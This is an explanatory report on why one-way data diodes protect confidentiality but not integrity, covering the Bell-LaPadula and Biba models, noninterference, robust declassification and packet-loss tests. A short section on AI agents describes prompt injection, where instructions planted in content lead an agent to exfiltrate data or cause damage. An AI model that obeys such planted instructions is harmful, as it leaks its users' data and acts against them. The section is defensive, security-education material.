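# Why one-way data flow protects confidentiality but not integrity

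## What a data diode does, and the two kinds of harm

A data diode is a network device that is physically able to carry data in only one direction. Governments use diodes mainly to bring information into classified networks without letting secrets out. Nuclear power plants mostly use them in the opposite direction, to send readings out of the plant's control system without letting anyone outside send anything in. *Data Diode*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, also lists the names "unidirectional gateway" and "deterministic one-way boundary device".

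The guarantee is unusually strong for a security product because it depends on the absence of hardware to send data back, not on correct software. It is also narrow, because a diode that points into a secret network stops leaks through that link but does not check what arrives. A malicious file can get through as easily as a legitimate one.

### Secret networks and why they import data

Governments grade information by the damage its release would do, and they commonly run a separate network for each grade. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) gives the example of a department with an internet-connected network for everyday work and another network for SECRET material. The more secret of any two networks is called the high side and the less secret one the low side, so a SECRET network is the high side relative to the everyday network and the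 low side relative to a TOP SECRET one. Data on these networks often carries a label that records how secret the data is, how much trust its source deserves, or both.

The simplest way to protect a high side is to connect it to nothing, an arrangement called an air gap. Few organisations can work that way for long. Analysts need maps, news and intelligence feeds, much of which comes from less secret networks. Staff need documents that colleagues wrote on the office system. The computers need patches, which software makers publish on the internet. So every working high side has an import path, by which data enters, and most also have an export path, by which data leaves. Exporting secret material requires declassification, a decision to release it to readers who were not previously allowed to see it.

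When two systems have no network link, people carry files between them on USB drives. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, call this cumbersome and insecure. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers the air gap lost once removable media passes between the systems, since malware can travel on the drive. A diode replaces the drive with a permanent link whose direction software cannot change.

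### Confidentiality and integrity

Security engineers classify harms to a network by the property each one damages. Confidentiality means that secrets reach only the people and systems permitted to have them. Integrity means that only sufficiently trusted people and systems change data or behaviour. Availability means that authorised users can use their systems when they need them.

Integrity is the broadest of these terms. It covers systems as well as information, so a workstation that runs an attacker's program has lost its integrity even if every document on it is still accurate. The US legal definition, which NIST reproduces, covers improper destruction as well as improper modification, so a wiped disk is an integrity failure and usually an availability failure too.

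Confidentiality and integrity can fail independently. A spy who photographs a file and puts it back has broken confidentiality without changing the data. A saboteur who corrupts a database without reading it has broken only integrity. The distinction matters for diodes because the direction of a link affects the two properties in opposite ways.

### How a diode differs from a firewall

Most organisations guard the boundary between networks with a firewall, which passes or drops traffic according to a set of software rules. Firewalls are flexible because an administrator can permit one kind of traffic, block another, and change the rules later. NIST's 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* describes them as typically the primary means of protecting industrial control equipment.

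The flexibility of a firewall's software rule set is also its weak point, as Scott (2015) observes in *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems*. An administrator can get a rule wrong, and an attacker who knows of a flaw in the firewall's own software can take over the device and rewrite the rules. Well-funded attackers hold in reserve zero-days, which are vulnerabilities for which no patch yet exists. This is why Story and den Besten do not count firewalls as diodes.

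A data diode lets data travel in only one direction, and it does not rely on software to enforce this. In a common design, the link is an optical fibre with a transmitter at the sending end and none in use at the receiving end. Even if malware changes every setting on the receiving computer, it cannot send light back along the fibre. A misconfigured device or network cannot accidentally restore two-way traffic either, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes as a main benefit in guidance it published with seven partner agencies in January 2026 (*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*).

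Much ordinary networking does not work across a data diode. When one computer sends a file to another, the receiver normally acknowledges what has arrived and asks again for whatever is missing. A diode blocks these replies, so the sender cannot know what arrived. It has to use a protocol that needs no reply and add enough redundancy for the receiver to cope with losses. Browsing the web and logging in to a remote machine need traffic both ways, so a single diode cannot support either.

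### Two ways to point it

Military and intelligence agencies install the diode so that documents, feeds and patches can flow from the low side to the high side, but no data can flow back. The theory comes from the Bell-LaPadula model, a formal account of secrecy from the 1970s. If no information can leave a system that holds secrets, the secrets stay confidential even after an attacker has compromised that system. *Diodes* (2025), from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, gives a more practical reason. It argues that a diode forces incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths, which makes it much harder for an attacker to use one path both to launch an attack and to carry off the results. It also requires a high-assurance diode in any one-way gateway whose higher network is classified CONFIDENTIAL or above.

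At power plants and other industrial sites, readings such as a turbine's temperature are rarely very secret, but a forged command to the turbine could injure people. Engineers therefore point the diode outward, from the control system to the business network. Industrial networks commonly have numbered layers, with sensors and valves at the bottom and office systems at the top. NIST gives the example of a one-way gateway between layers 2 and 3, which may protect layer 2 and below from an attack at layer 3 or above. This matches the Biba model, in which less trusted systems can't corrupt a trusted system that receives nothing from them.

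In practice the plant copies its database of readings outward, and office staff query the copy. NCSC recommends this pattern and notes that a plant under threat can cut its other connections and leave the diode running, so engineers elsewhere can still see what the machinery is doing.

The terms "high side" and "low side" fit the secret network better than the plant. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that they suit cases where confidentiality comes first, and that sensitivity and trust may be related differently in critical infrastructure. The table therefore names the network at each end instead.

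| Direction | Typical use | What the direction protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inward, from a less secret network to a secret one | Importing documents, intelligence feeds and patches | Confidentiality of the secret network: nothing leaves through the link | Integrity and availability of the secret network: hostile data can enter |
| Outward, from a control system to a business network | Publishing readings and logs | Integrity of the control system: no command or malware enters through the link | Confidentiality of the control system: whatever its computers transmit gets out |

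In both rows, the diode blocks only what would travel through the link. With an outward diode, a contractor can still plug an infected laptop into the plant network, or a technician can install a tampered update by hand. NCSC lists infected devices and vulnerable updates as ordinary routes of contamination. Similarly, an employee behind an inward diode can still walk out with a printout.

The gap is bigger when the high side must also export data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a common arrangement for two-way transfer, with one diode pointing up, another pointing down, and filters around each. Each diode still works, but together they form a loop. Malicious software can come in on the upward path and try to send secrets back on the downward one, which the agency lists as a separate threat. The software might hide the secrets inside an ordinary-looking picture or use a covert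 channel, a route that was not built to carry information but can, such as the timing of replies. For complex file types, the agency concedes that filters can only reduce how much leaks this way.

### One document, followed through

A single file can illustrate the difference between the two harms. Suppose an analyst on a SECRET network wants a commercial report on shipping. An attacker has broken into the supplier's computers and added a macro to the report. A macro is a small program stored inside a document, and office software can run it when somebody opens the file.

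A colleague on the low side downloads the report and places it in the transfer queue. The sending program splits the file into packets, which cross the diode, and a program on the high side reassembles them. That program may compute a checksum, a short number derived from the file's contents, to confirm that nothing is missing. The whole file arrives intact, including the macro. Reducing packet loss makes a diode deliver both harmless and malicious files more reliably.

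When the analyst opens the report, the macro runs with the analyst's permissions. It can change figures in shared assessments, delete folders, or copy itself to other machines. Any of these compromises the high side's integrity, even though the diode has worked correctly.

Next the macro attempts exfiltration, which means sending secret data out to the attacker. It gathers documents and tries to contact a server on the internet. This would often succeed on an ordinary office network, but here the high-side end of the diode cannot transmit, so the documents cannot leave unless the network has another exit.

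The blocked return path gives integrity some indirect protection. The attacker cannot see whether the macro ran, look around the network, or send the macro new instructions through the same link. Everything the macro will do has to be in the file beforehand, or in another file that somebody later imports. This rules out many intrusions that an attacker would have to guide step by step, but not attacks that need little or no guidance, such as deleting files.

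A data diode can stop leaks through the link without its designer knowing anything about the data, because the missing transmitter blocks all outbound traffic, secret or not. To stop the hostile report, somebody has to tell it apart from a legitimate one. Their direction doesn't help, because both travel the same way down the same fibre. They differ in their contents and in what the receiving software will do with them. Reversing the diode would keep the macro out, but it would also keep out all the maps and patches the link was built to import.

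A network that has to import data therefore needs a way to decide whether to trust each item, as well as a one-way link. Endorsement is the technical name for deciding to treat data from an untrusted source as trusted, usually after a check. Government networks build these checks into a cross-domain solution, the whole set of devices and controls through which data passes between networks of different classification. A diode is often one component. NCSC writes that "a diode solely ensures data directionality", and it does not count a design as "cross domain" if the diode takes in untrusted content and ordinary software on the trusted side then tries to make it safe. In that design, a hostile file can attack the software that reads it. NCSC's later guidance, *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), presents cross-domain security as a way of managing the risks in data flows, rather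 than as a single device that removes them.

### AI agents

The same two harms arise for AI agents, which are language models that can call programs, known as tools, to run commands, open web pages or send mail. Their characteristic weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them. Current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, according to NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025). A planted instruction is similar to a macro, except that an administrator can switch macros off and still let people read the document, whereas an agent receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text. Many agents also have an import path and an export path open at once, so an attacker may use a planted instruction to exfiltrate data, cause damage,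 or both. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a test that reach the attacker's goal.

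## What the formal security models prove

Much of the theory behind one-way links comes from work that the US Air Force funded in the 1970s at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor. The Air Force wanted one computer to hold secrets at several classification levels and serve users with different clearances, without information leaking between levels. The resulting rules concern programs and files on a single machine, but they apply equally well to two networks joined by a link.

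### Bell and LaPadula's rules for secrets

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula divided a computer into subjects, the running programs that act for users, and objects, such as files, that hold information. Every subject and object has a secrecy level. A subject can observe an object, which takes information out of it, or alter it, which puts information in. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restates the model in modern notation. Leaving out its bookkeeping, there are two rules:

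- No read up: a subject may observe an object only if the object's secrecy level is no higher than the subject's.
- No write down: a subject may alter an object only if the object's secrecy level is no lower than the subject's.

The second rule deals with a program that has a secret file open for reading and an unclassified file open for writing, and might copy secrets into the unclassified file. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) argued that after such a copy the unclassified file's recorded level would no longer match its contents, so the system could no longer control who saw them. The rule bans that combination of accesses, so nobody has to detect the copying. It is therefore effective even against hostile software, which the modellers had in mind. A passage from their 1976 report, quoted by Rushby, describes a "malicious program" putting secrets into a container with too low a label.

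The guarantee comes from chaining the two rules together. Suppose a program reads file 1 and writes file 2, and another program reads file 2 and writes file 3. Writing L for secrecy level, the rules give

L(file 1) ≤ L(program 1) ≤ L(file 2) ≤ L(program 2) ≤ L(file 3).

However long the chain, information can only move to an equal or higher level. The argument uses no facts about what the programs do.

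Bell's one exception lets trusted subjects ignore the no-write-down rule, provided somebody has shown that they will not mix secrets in this way. Practical systems need some exception like this because otherwise nobody could declassify anything.

Neither rule stops a low-level program from altering a high-level file. The model has an access mode for this, called append, which lets a subject alter an object but not observe it. An unclassified program may append to a top secret file. An inward data diode likewise lets the low side write to the high side without seeing the result.

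### Biba's rules for trust

Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, addressed sabotage in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He gave every subject and object an integrity level in addition to its secrecy level. An object's integrity level reflects the damage that an unauthorised change to it could do, just as its secrecy level reflects the damage from disclosure. Biba examined several sets of rules and recommended the one he called strict integrity, which Young's lecture notes, *Modeling Integrity*, identify as what people now usually mean by "the Biba model". Its no-read-down and no-write-up rules are the Bell-LaPadula rules with the inequalities reversed.

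| | Bell-LaPadula, with secrecy level L | Biba's strict integrity, with integrity level I |
|---|---|---|
| A subject may observe an object if | L(object) ≤ L(subject) | I(subject) ≤ I(object) |
| A subject may alter an object if | L(subject) ≤ L(object) | I(object) ≤ I(subject) |
| Along any chain of reads and writes | Secrecy level never falls | Integrity level never rises |

Biba's ban on trusted programs reading untrusted data is less intuitive than his ban on untrusted programs overwriting trusted data. His reason was that sabotage can be indirect. He compared direct sabotage to a knife attack and indirect sabotage to poison hidden in food. For example, a military logistics program might call a library routine to find the best route. If a saboteur can change that routine, the program will produce bad plans even though nobody has touched the program itself. For a similar reason, a third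 rule forbids a subject to call on a more trusted one to act for it.

Biba acknowledged that the model's guarantee is only as good as the integrity levels people assign, and that it does little about honest mistakes by programs authorized to make changes. Within those limits, it is as rigorous as the Bell-LaPadula guarantee. But applied to an inward diode, the model forbids an analyst's trusted software from reading a report from an untrusted source, even though the link exists to deliver such reports.

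### Why one ranking cannot serve both purposes

A single ranking for both secrecy and trust would place the SECRET network above the office network on both. Biba thought that a person's confidentiality and integrity levels would usually be similar, since somebody trusted not to leak information is unlikely to sabotage it.

But a single ranking makes the two models forbid all flow between levels. For information to go from A to B, Bell-LaPadula requires L(A) ≤ L(B), and Biba requires I(B) ≤ I(A). If I and L are the same number, these become

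L(A) ≤ L(B) and L(B) ≤ L(A),

so L(A) = L(B). Course notes by Ray (2018) reach the same conclusion. Each network may talk only to itself, an arrangement that Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, uses as a trivial example of an information flow policy.

The two models don't conflict when the less secret system is also the more trusted one, as may be the case with a power plant's control system. Sending readings out from that system satisfies both models, which is part of why an outward diode is easier to reason about.

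The general remedy is to give every item two independent labels, one for secrecy and one for integrity. Biba's example was a database of interstate transport routes. Almost everyone may read it, but very few people should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. The database therefore needs low secrecy and high integrity, which a single level cannot express. Applying both sets of rules to the separate labels gives the following permissions, which Biba also worked out.

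| | Object more secret than subject | Object equally secret | Object less secret than subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object more trusted than subject | Neither | Observe | Observe |
| Object equally trusted | Alter | Observe and alter | Observe |
| Object less trusted than subject | Alter | Alter | Neither |

The two "neither" cells describe an ordinary import. When an analyst's program on the secret network opens a report from the internet, the report is both less secret and less trusted than the program (bottom right). When the low-side sender writes directly into a trusted file on the high side, the file is both more secret and more trusted than the sender (top left). So separate labels don't permit every import, but they do permit data that is public and trusted, such as a software patch from a reliable maker, if somebody has good grounds for labelling the patch as trusted.

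### Denning's lattice and the product of two orders

Programs combine data from many sources, so a labelling scheme also has to determine how to label the result. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) supplied the general theory. A flow policy has a set of classes, a relation A → B meaning that information in class A may move to class B, and an operator ⊕ that gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. If a program adds a number of class A to a number of class B, the sum belongs to class A ⊕ B.

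Denning showed that a consistent policy restricts how → and ⊕ can behave. If A → B and B → C, then A → C must hold too, because otherwise a program could move data from A to C through B even though the policy forbids the direct flow. Similarly, A ⊕ B has to be the lowest class that both A and B can flow into. Together with a few mild assumptions, these requirements make the classes a lattice, a partial order in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Two classes in a lattice can be unordered. For example, medical records and criminal records can be separate classes, with neither allowed to flow into the other and a combined class above both.

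Denning's examples concern secrecy, but the product of two lattices is also a lattice, and Biba used this to add integrity. Each item has a secrecy level and an integrity level, and information may flow from one item to another if the secrecy level does not fall and the integrity level does not rise. The combination of two items has the higher of their secrecy levels and the lower of their integrity levels.

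Two levels of confidentiality and two of integrity give four labels. "Public and trusted" is at the bottom, and data with that label may flow anywhere. "Public and untrusted" and "secret and trusted" are in the middle, and data may not flow between them in either direction. "Secret and untrusted" is at the top. An analyst who pastes figures from an imported report (public, untrusted) into an internal assessment (secret, trusted) therefore gets a document that is secret and untrusted.

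A document labelled both secret and untrusted sits at the top of the lattice. Information can flow into that class from every other class but cannot flow out, so an analyst may neither release the document nor use it where the organisation requires trusted data. If a network freely mixes imported data into its own files, most of its holdings will gradually end up in this class unless it has a procedure for moving data back down. Researchers have recently attached similar labels to the data that AI agents handle, and they face the same gradual build-up.

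Labels must account for how data affects a program's decisions as well as where the data is copied. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", which sets b to 0 if a is 0. Suppose b starts at 1. If b is still 1 afterwards, a cannot have been 0, so b carries information about a even though the assignment never ran. Denning calls this an implicit flow. The same logic holds for integrity: if a trusted program's action depends on an untrusted value, its result depends on the untrusted source, even if the program copies nothing from that source.

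### Noninterference

The rules so far govern file permissions, and a system can obey them while defeating their purpose. For example, a computer could relabel any file as unclassified whenever an uncleared user asks to read it. No subject would ever read above its level, but uncleared users could read every file. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, prefers a definition based on what each party can observe, partly because such perverse cases are easy to build.

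Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed that definition, called noninterference, in 1982. One party does not interfere with another if nothing it does can affect what the other sees. In Rushby's version, a machine starts in a fixed state and carries out a sequence of actions α, each of which belongs to some party, or "domain". Then domain d performs one more action, a, and looks at the output. Let purge(α, d) be the same sequence with every action removed that belongs to a domain not allowed to influence d. The machine is secure if, for every α and a,

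output of a after α = output of a after purge(α, d).

In other words, d cannot tell whether the forbidden actions ever happened.

For an inward diode, confidentiality requires that the high side not interfere with the low side. This means that the low side's outputs must stay the same if we delete all high-side actions from the history. Those actions include typing in a secret and running a program that tries to send it out.

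Checking every possible history would be impossible, but Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem" reduces the problem to conditions on single steps. Applied to the low side, they are:

1. If two states of the whole system look the same to the low side, its actions produce the same outputs in both.
2. If two states look the same to the low side, they still look the same after any one action is applied to both.
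3. A high-side action leaves the low side's view unchanged.

If all three conditions hold, the system is secure by induction on the length of the history. When only a diode connects two networks, the low side's view is the state of the low-side machines. Their behaviour depends on that state and their own inputs, which gives the first two conditions. The third holds because the high side has no transmitter that could reach the low-side machines. The proof applies whatever software the high side runs. It requires the model to include everything the low side can observe, so it would not cover a covert channel in a real device.

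Perfect integrity, in the same sense, reverses the requirement, so the low side must not interfere with the high side. If we delete every message the low side sent, everything the high side outputs must stay the same. But an import path is useful only if at least one message changes something that someone on the high side sees or does. Any such change violates the integrity condition, so no useful import path can provide perfect integrity.

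Adding a filter does not get around this proof, because we can treat the filter as part of the high side. The low side interferes whenever a message gets through and affects the high side, and a link that never carries such a message is useless.

This result uses a very demanding definition of integrity, under which the low side must have no influence on the high side. Biba, however, described integrity as keeping to a well-defined code of behaviour, and a high side that updates its map when a correct map arrives is behaving as its owners want. The result matters because a correct map and a forged one both change the high side, so noninterference cannot distinguish them. Telling them apart takes the kind of check that the shipping report needed.

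Confidentiality differs from integrity because it is acceptable for the secret network to have no influence on the office network, which works perfectly well without any information from it. I think this would explain the whole asymmetry if there were no export paths, which this report covers later.

### A worked example

A small system shows both results. The high side holds a secret s and a setting v. The low side sends a message m through the diode, and the high side sets v to m. Each value is either 0 or 1.

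| Secret s | Message m | What the low side sees | Setting v afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Its own message, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Its own message, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Its own message, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Its own message, 1 | 1 |

Changing s while holding m fixed tests confidentiality. The low side's view is the same in rows 1 and 3, and in rows 2 and 4, so the low side learns nothing about s. Changing m while holding s fixed tests integrity. The setting v changes every time, so the low side controls it completely.

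An attacker on the low side who knows the rule and chose m also knows v, and so doesn't need a reply to know that v has changed. The attacker can predict the effect of such an attack even though the missing return path hides s.

Suppose the high side accepts a one-byte setting, which has 256 possible values, and a filter rejects everything except 0, 1, 2 and 3. That may be a large improvement if the other 252 values would have crashed the machine. But if 2 is the right setting today and 3 is dangerous, the filter won't stop the sender from choosing 3, because it accepts both.

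### Ways of accepting imported data

Biba considered a gentler alternative to banning untrusted reads, called the low-water mark. A program may read anything, but its integrity level then drops to the level of the least trusted object it has read:

new level of program = min(old level of program, level of object).

A program may alter only objects at or below its current integrity level. If a word processor opens the shipping report with the hostile macro, the word processor becomes untrusted. The macro can then spoil other untrusted files but not the trusted assessments. Biba proved that under this rule, integrity never rises along a chain of reads and writes.

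The result about useful imports still holds, because the trusted files are safe only to the extent that the report does not affect them. In the worked example, a program that reads m loses the right to set v if v is trusted. A program can also lock itself out of files it needs halfway through a job, and the only way to recover is to restart it. Biba preferred strict integrity partly for this reason.

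Another of Biba's options, the ring policy, lets programs read untrusted data without losing their integrity level and makes them responsible for checking it. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, this policy assumes that subjects process their inputs correctly. That assumption fails when a hostile document exploits a flaw in the program that opens it. *A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity* (Karger, Austel and Toll, 2000) presents a later model intended to solve many of the perceived drawbacks of Biba's.

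David Clark and David Wilson based their 1987 model on commercial practice. A bank, for example, has to take instructions from customers it doesn't fully trust, and it does so through fixed procedures. The model separates constrained data items, whose validity the system guarantees, from unconstrained ones, such as anything a user types in. Only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained items. A procedure that takes unconstrained input must either convert each possible value into a valid constrained item or reject it. The model also requires separation of duty, so whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.

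Clark and Wilson's condition is weaker than noninterference but far more useful. It allows m to affect v, provided that every possible m leaves the system in a valid state. The hard part is defining "valid" and certifying the procedure. For a bank transfer, validity might mean that the books still balance. It is much harder to define for an intelligence report, which can be false even if it is well formed and contains no macros.

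A transformation procedure that accepts outside input performs endorsement, which raises the input's integrity level, just as declassification lowers an item's secrecy level. Both deliberately break the ordinary flow rules, so a designer has to confine them to a few places and examine those places closely.

Noninterference can describe this confinement with an intransitive policy. For endorsement, the low side may influence a checker, which may influence the high side, but the low side may not influence the high side directly. In Rushby's equivalent for secrecy, top secret information may reach a lower level only through a trusted "downgrader". Goguen and Meseguer's original method for such policies was incorrect, and J. Thomas Haigh and William Young later found a satisfactory definition. Rushby argued that their unwinding theorem was wrong, and checked his own by computer.

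Even a correct proof of this kind can establish only that all imported data went through the checker, not that its decisions were correct. Rushby says of the components on the permitted route, "It is a separate problem to specify what those components must do."

### Whether a corrupted high side will leak anyway

One could object that separating the two harms makes no practical difference. An attacker who controls programs on the high side can presumably make them leak secrets stored there, so a failure of integrity would soon become a failure of confidentiality.

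This objection is strong for an ordinary shared computer, where software enforces the Bell-LaPadula rules. An attacker who can modify that software can turn the rules off, and Biba devoted much of his report to protecting it from modification.

The objection fails for an inward diode with no export path. Suppose the rule v := m in the example were replaced with any program, even one the attacker wrote, that reads s and m and changes everything on the high side. The "what the low side sees" column would stay the same, because nothing in it comes from the high side. The attacker could erase or overwrite s, but could not learn it through the link. In this sense, as Story and den Besten note, the confidentiality guarantee covers a compromised system.

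But most working networks have an export path, and for them the objection is largely right. Suppose the high side holds two secrets, s₁ and s₂. Its owners allow s₁, perhaps a weather forecast, to go to the low side, but not s₂, perhaps a ship's position. The export program releases s₁ if v = 0 and s₂ if v = 1. The import rule is still v := m, and the honest sender always sends 0.

| s₁ | s₂ | Released when m = 0 | Released when m = 1 |
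|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

While m = 0, an observer on the low side learns s₁ but nothing about s₂, because the first two rows look identical from there. An attacker who sends m = 1 receives s₂ instead, and one who sends 0 and then 1 gets both.

Both diodes worked, and the release program followed its instructions. All the released data went through the approved downgrader, so the system satisfied an intransitive policy like Rushby's. The leak happened because an untrusted message controlled a decision about secrets. This is one of Denning's implicit flows, and a system that tracked integrity labels would have marked v as untrusted before the release program used it.

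### Robust declassification

In 2001, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers named the missing requirement "robust declassification". Declassification is robust if an attacker who can interfere with a system learns no more about its secrets than one who only watches it. The system may still release information, but attackers can't make it release more by interfering.

The example fails this test, because an attacker who only watches learns s₁, while one who interferes can also learn s₂. One repair is to always release s₁, regardless of v. Another is to let only a trusted person or program on the high side set v, and to store imported messages in another variable. With either repair, m may still do damage elsewhere on the high side, but it no longer affects what comes out.

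An attacker who can't influence the choice of what to release may still be able to change its contents. Suppose the export program always releases s₁, the weather forecast, but a hostile macro can first run s₁ := s₂, which replaces the forecast with the ship's position. The program then sends the position labelled as the forecast. A robust release therefore needs both a trusted decision and trusted data. In a network with one diode in each direction, software exposed to imported files should be unable to write to the export queue or to the data the release program reads.

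Robustness does not establish that s₁ was safe to release, because the definition allows an observer to learn too much as long as the observer doesn't interfere. It can also be too strict. Suppose low-side users may request any record from a list already cleared for release. Their requests influence what comes out, so an active user learns more than a passive one. This violates robustness, even though the service is harmless if the list is correct. Myers and Zdancewic, with Andrei Sabelfeld, later relaxed the definition to allow for untrusted input that the system has explicitly endorsed. In this example, the system would endorse a request by checking that the record is on the list, using software that the requester cannot alter.

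## What tests of diode hardware show

The proof that one-way flow keeps secrets assumes that nothing on the high side can affect the low-side machines. Engineers have to build a link that meets this assumption, then get useful data across it without replies.

### Building a one-way link

Fibre-optic equipment suits data diodes because much of it uses one fibre for sending and another for receiving. In Stevens (1999), *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, a report for Australia's Department of Defence, the diode's essential feature is the absence of a cable from the high side's transmitter to the low side's receiver. An inspector can see that the cable is missing, but should also check that nobody has replaced the high side's light detector with a part that can also transmit. Stevens rules out devices that use a single fibre for both directions.

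An ordinary transceiver won't work unless it detects a signal from its partner, and the missing cable would have carried that signal. Stevens added a third transceiver just to shine light at the low side's receiver. Story and den Besten instead used a splitter and two media converters, which translate between copper network cable and fibre. One output of the splitter carries the sender's light to the receiving converter, and the other loops it back to the sender's own receiving port, so the sender detects a signal. They covered the receiving converter's transmit port with electrical tape. They spent about $70 in total, while some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000.

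Commercial diode makers often remove the transmitter from one end and the receiver from the other, according to *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2022).

### Sending without replies

Many applications use TCP, which requires a handshake and acknowledgements. Diode software generally uses UDP, which needs neither. To keep TCP applications working, engineers put a proxy at each end of the diode to imitate the missing side of the TCP exchange.

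In the setup Chan and Zhou describe, the sending proxy acts as the destination, so it completes the greeting, acknowledges each message and forwards the contents through the diode. The receiving proxy acts as the source and opens a new connection to the real destination, but it forwards none of the destination's replies. The source can therefore get an acknowledgement for a message that never reaches its destination.

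Stevens's prototype gave every file and email a serial number so that software on the high side could list any that were missing. Somebody then had to tell the low side what to resend. Stevens warned against sending that list electronically because it could become a covert channel.

### The 2026 packet-loss experiments

Story and den Besten measured how often data crossed their diode intact. In each trial, they sent 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data and compared checksums at the two ends. They ran 10,000 trials (1.25 terabytes) per configuration.

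The first tests used a bare program with no repair features to find out where packets disappeared. On Linux, 99.99% of the loss happened after the packets had crossed the fibre. The operating system keeps arriving packets in a buffer until the receiving program reads them, and it discards new arrivals when the buffer is full. The default Linux buffer holds 213 kilobytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second link can fill in under two milliseconds. Buffer overflow accompanied all but eight of the 18,484 failures in 400,000 trials. Losses from other causes affected about one packet in 50 million.

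The buffer overflows when the receiving program pauses to do something else, such as writing out the data it has already received. At 500 megabits per second, only 32.62% of transfers succeeded when the main program did this work itself, but all of them succeeded when a helper thread did it alongside the main program.

Larger packets also helped on Linux, because the program had fewer of them to handle. With the helper thread and no speed limit, the share of transfers that succeeded rose from 9.85% with packets carrying 1,472 bytes to 99.95% with packets carrying 65,507 bytes. On Mac computers, larger packets were sometimes less reliable, but a larger buffer helped a lot.

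Stevens had suggested slowing the sender down if the receiver could not keep up. That usually worked in the new experiments. Without the helper thread, however, the program completed 99.61% of transfers with no speed limit but did far worse when limited to 500 megabits per second.

Story and den Besten then tested three existing programs and one of their own, pydiode. The general-purpose tool netcat has no repair features. UDPcast and lidi use forward error correction, sending extra packets that let the receiver reconstruct missing ones. In the simplest version, the sender transmits packets A and B and a third packet, A XOR B, where XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If A goes missing, the receiver computes B XOR (A XOR B), which equals A. The table shows some of the Linux results.

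| Program | Setting | Transfers completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | No options for reliability | 93.89% | 2.07 s, including a 1 s wait at the end |
| UDPcast | No error correction, no speed limit | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast | 32 repair packets per 128 data packets, 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi | 2% repair data (the default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi | 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
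| pydiode | Everything sent once, no speed limit | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode | Everything sent twice, no speed limit | 100% | 2.35 s |

Packets tend to be lost in clusters, so a copy sent right after the original may be lost too. By default, pydiode sends a group of 100 packets and then repeats the group, so it can recover from the loss of up to 100 packets in a row.

Completing all 10,000 trials is strong evidence of reliability, but the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an office sending 1,000 such files a day would lose one every three or four days. Commercial vendors publish no reliability data, so buyers can't tell whether the expensive products do better.

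### Accidental corruption and hostile content

To catch any remaining errors, pydiode ends each transfer with a digest, a 256-bit checksum of the data sent. The receiving program computes the same checksum from the data that arrived, and if even one bit has changed, the two checksums will almost certainly differ.

The digest would not have exposed the macro in the shipping report, because the macro was already in the file when the sending program computed the digest. An attacker who controls the sending computer can also change any file and compute a new digest for it. Error correction has the same limitation, since it rebuilds missing parts of a macro along with the rest of the file.

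If the analyst gets the digest directly from the supplier, by a route the attacker does not control, a mismatch shows that somebody changed the report after the supplier computed the digest. The digest does not help if the supplier is dishonest, or if the attacker altered the report before the supplier computed it.

"Integrity" can therefore mean that the bits arrived as sent, or that nobody untrusted has influenced the system that receives them. Story and den Besten's trials provide good evidence about the first but none about the second, because they used random data, which nobody wrote to deceive the receiver.

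Stevens had already separated the two problems in 1999, and pointed out that any method of importing data carries a threat from hostile files. Virus checkers used alongside the diode can reduce that threat, but with less assurance than the diode gives for confidentiality.

### What a security certificate covers

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating security products. The maker writes a security target, which lists the threats the product counters, the assumptions about its surroundings and the requirements it meets. Evaluators then check the product against it. The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how rigorous the checking is. A product can reach the top level while countering only one threat.

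*Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) specifies assurance level EAL7+ for a diode made by the Dutch company Fox Crypto. This level requires a formal model of the security policy. The only threat it lists is that a user or program on the receiving side sends data back through the diode, either leaking the receiver's secrets or tampering with the sender. When the receiver is the network that needs protection, "only the confidentiality claim is used".

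None of the requirements concerns the content of the data. The device has no software or memory, and it passes on everything it receives without interpreting it. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh list email and software updates among the things a secret network might import through it.

The guarantee also depends on three assumptions:

- **Physical security.** The owner protects the diode to the stricter of the two networks' standards.
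- **Power.** Nobody on the receiving network can control the diode's power supply. Otherwise malware there could switch the diode on and off, and the sending network could read the interruptions as a signal.
- **Connections.** Diodes of this model are the only link between the two networks, and they all point the same way.

Because of the last assumption, the security target does not cover the common arrangement with one diode in each direction. A diode also does not block physical emissions such as light, sound and radio waves. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* collects research showing that malware already on an isolated machine can leak data through these emissions.

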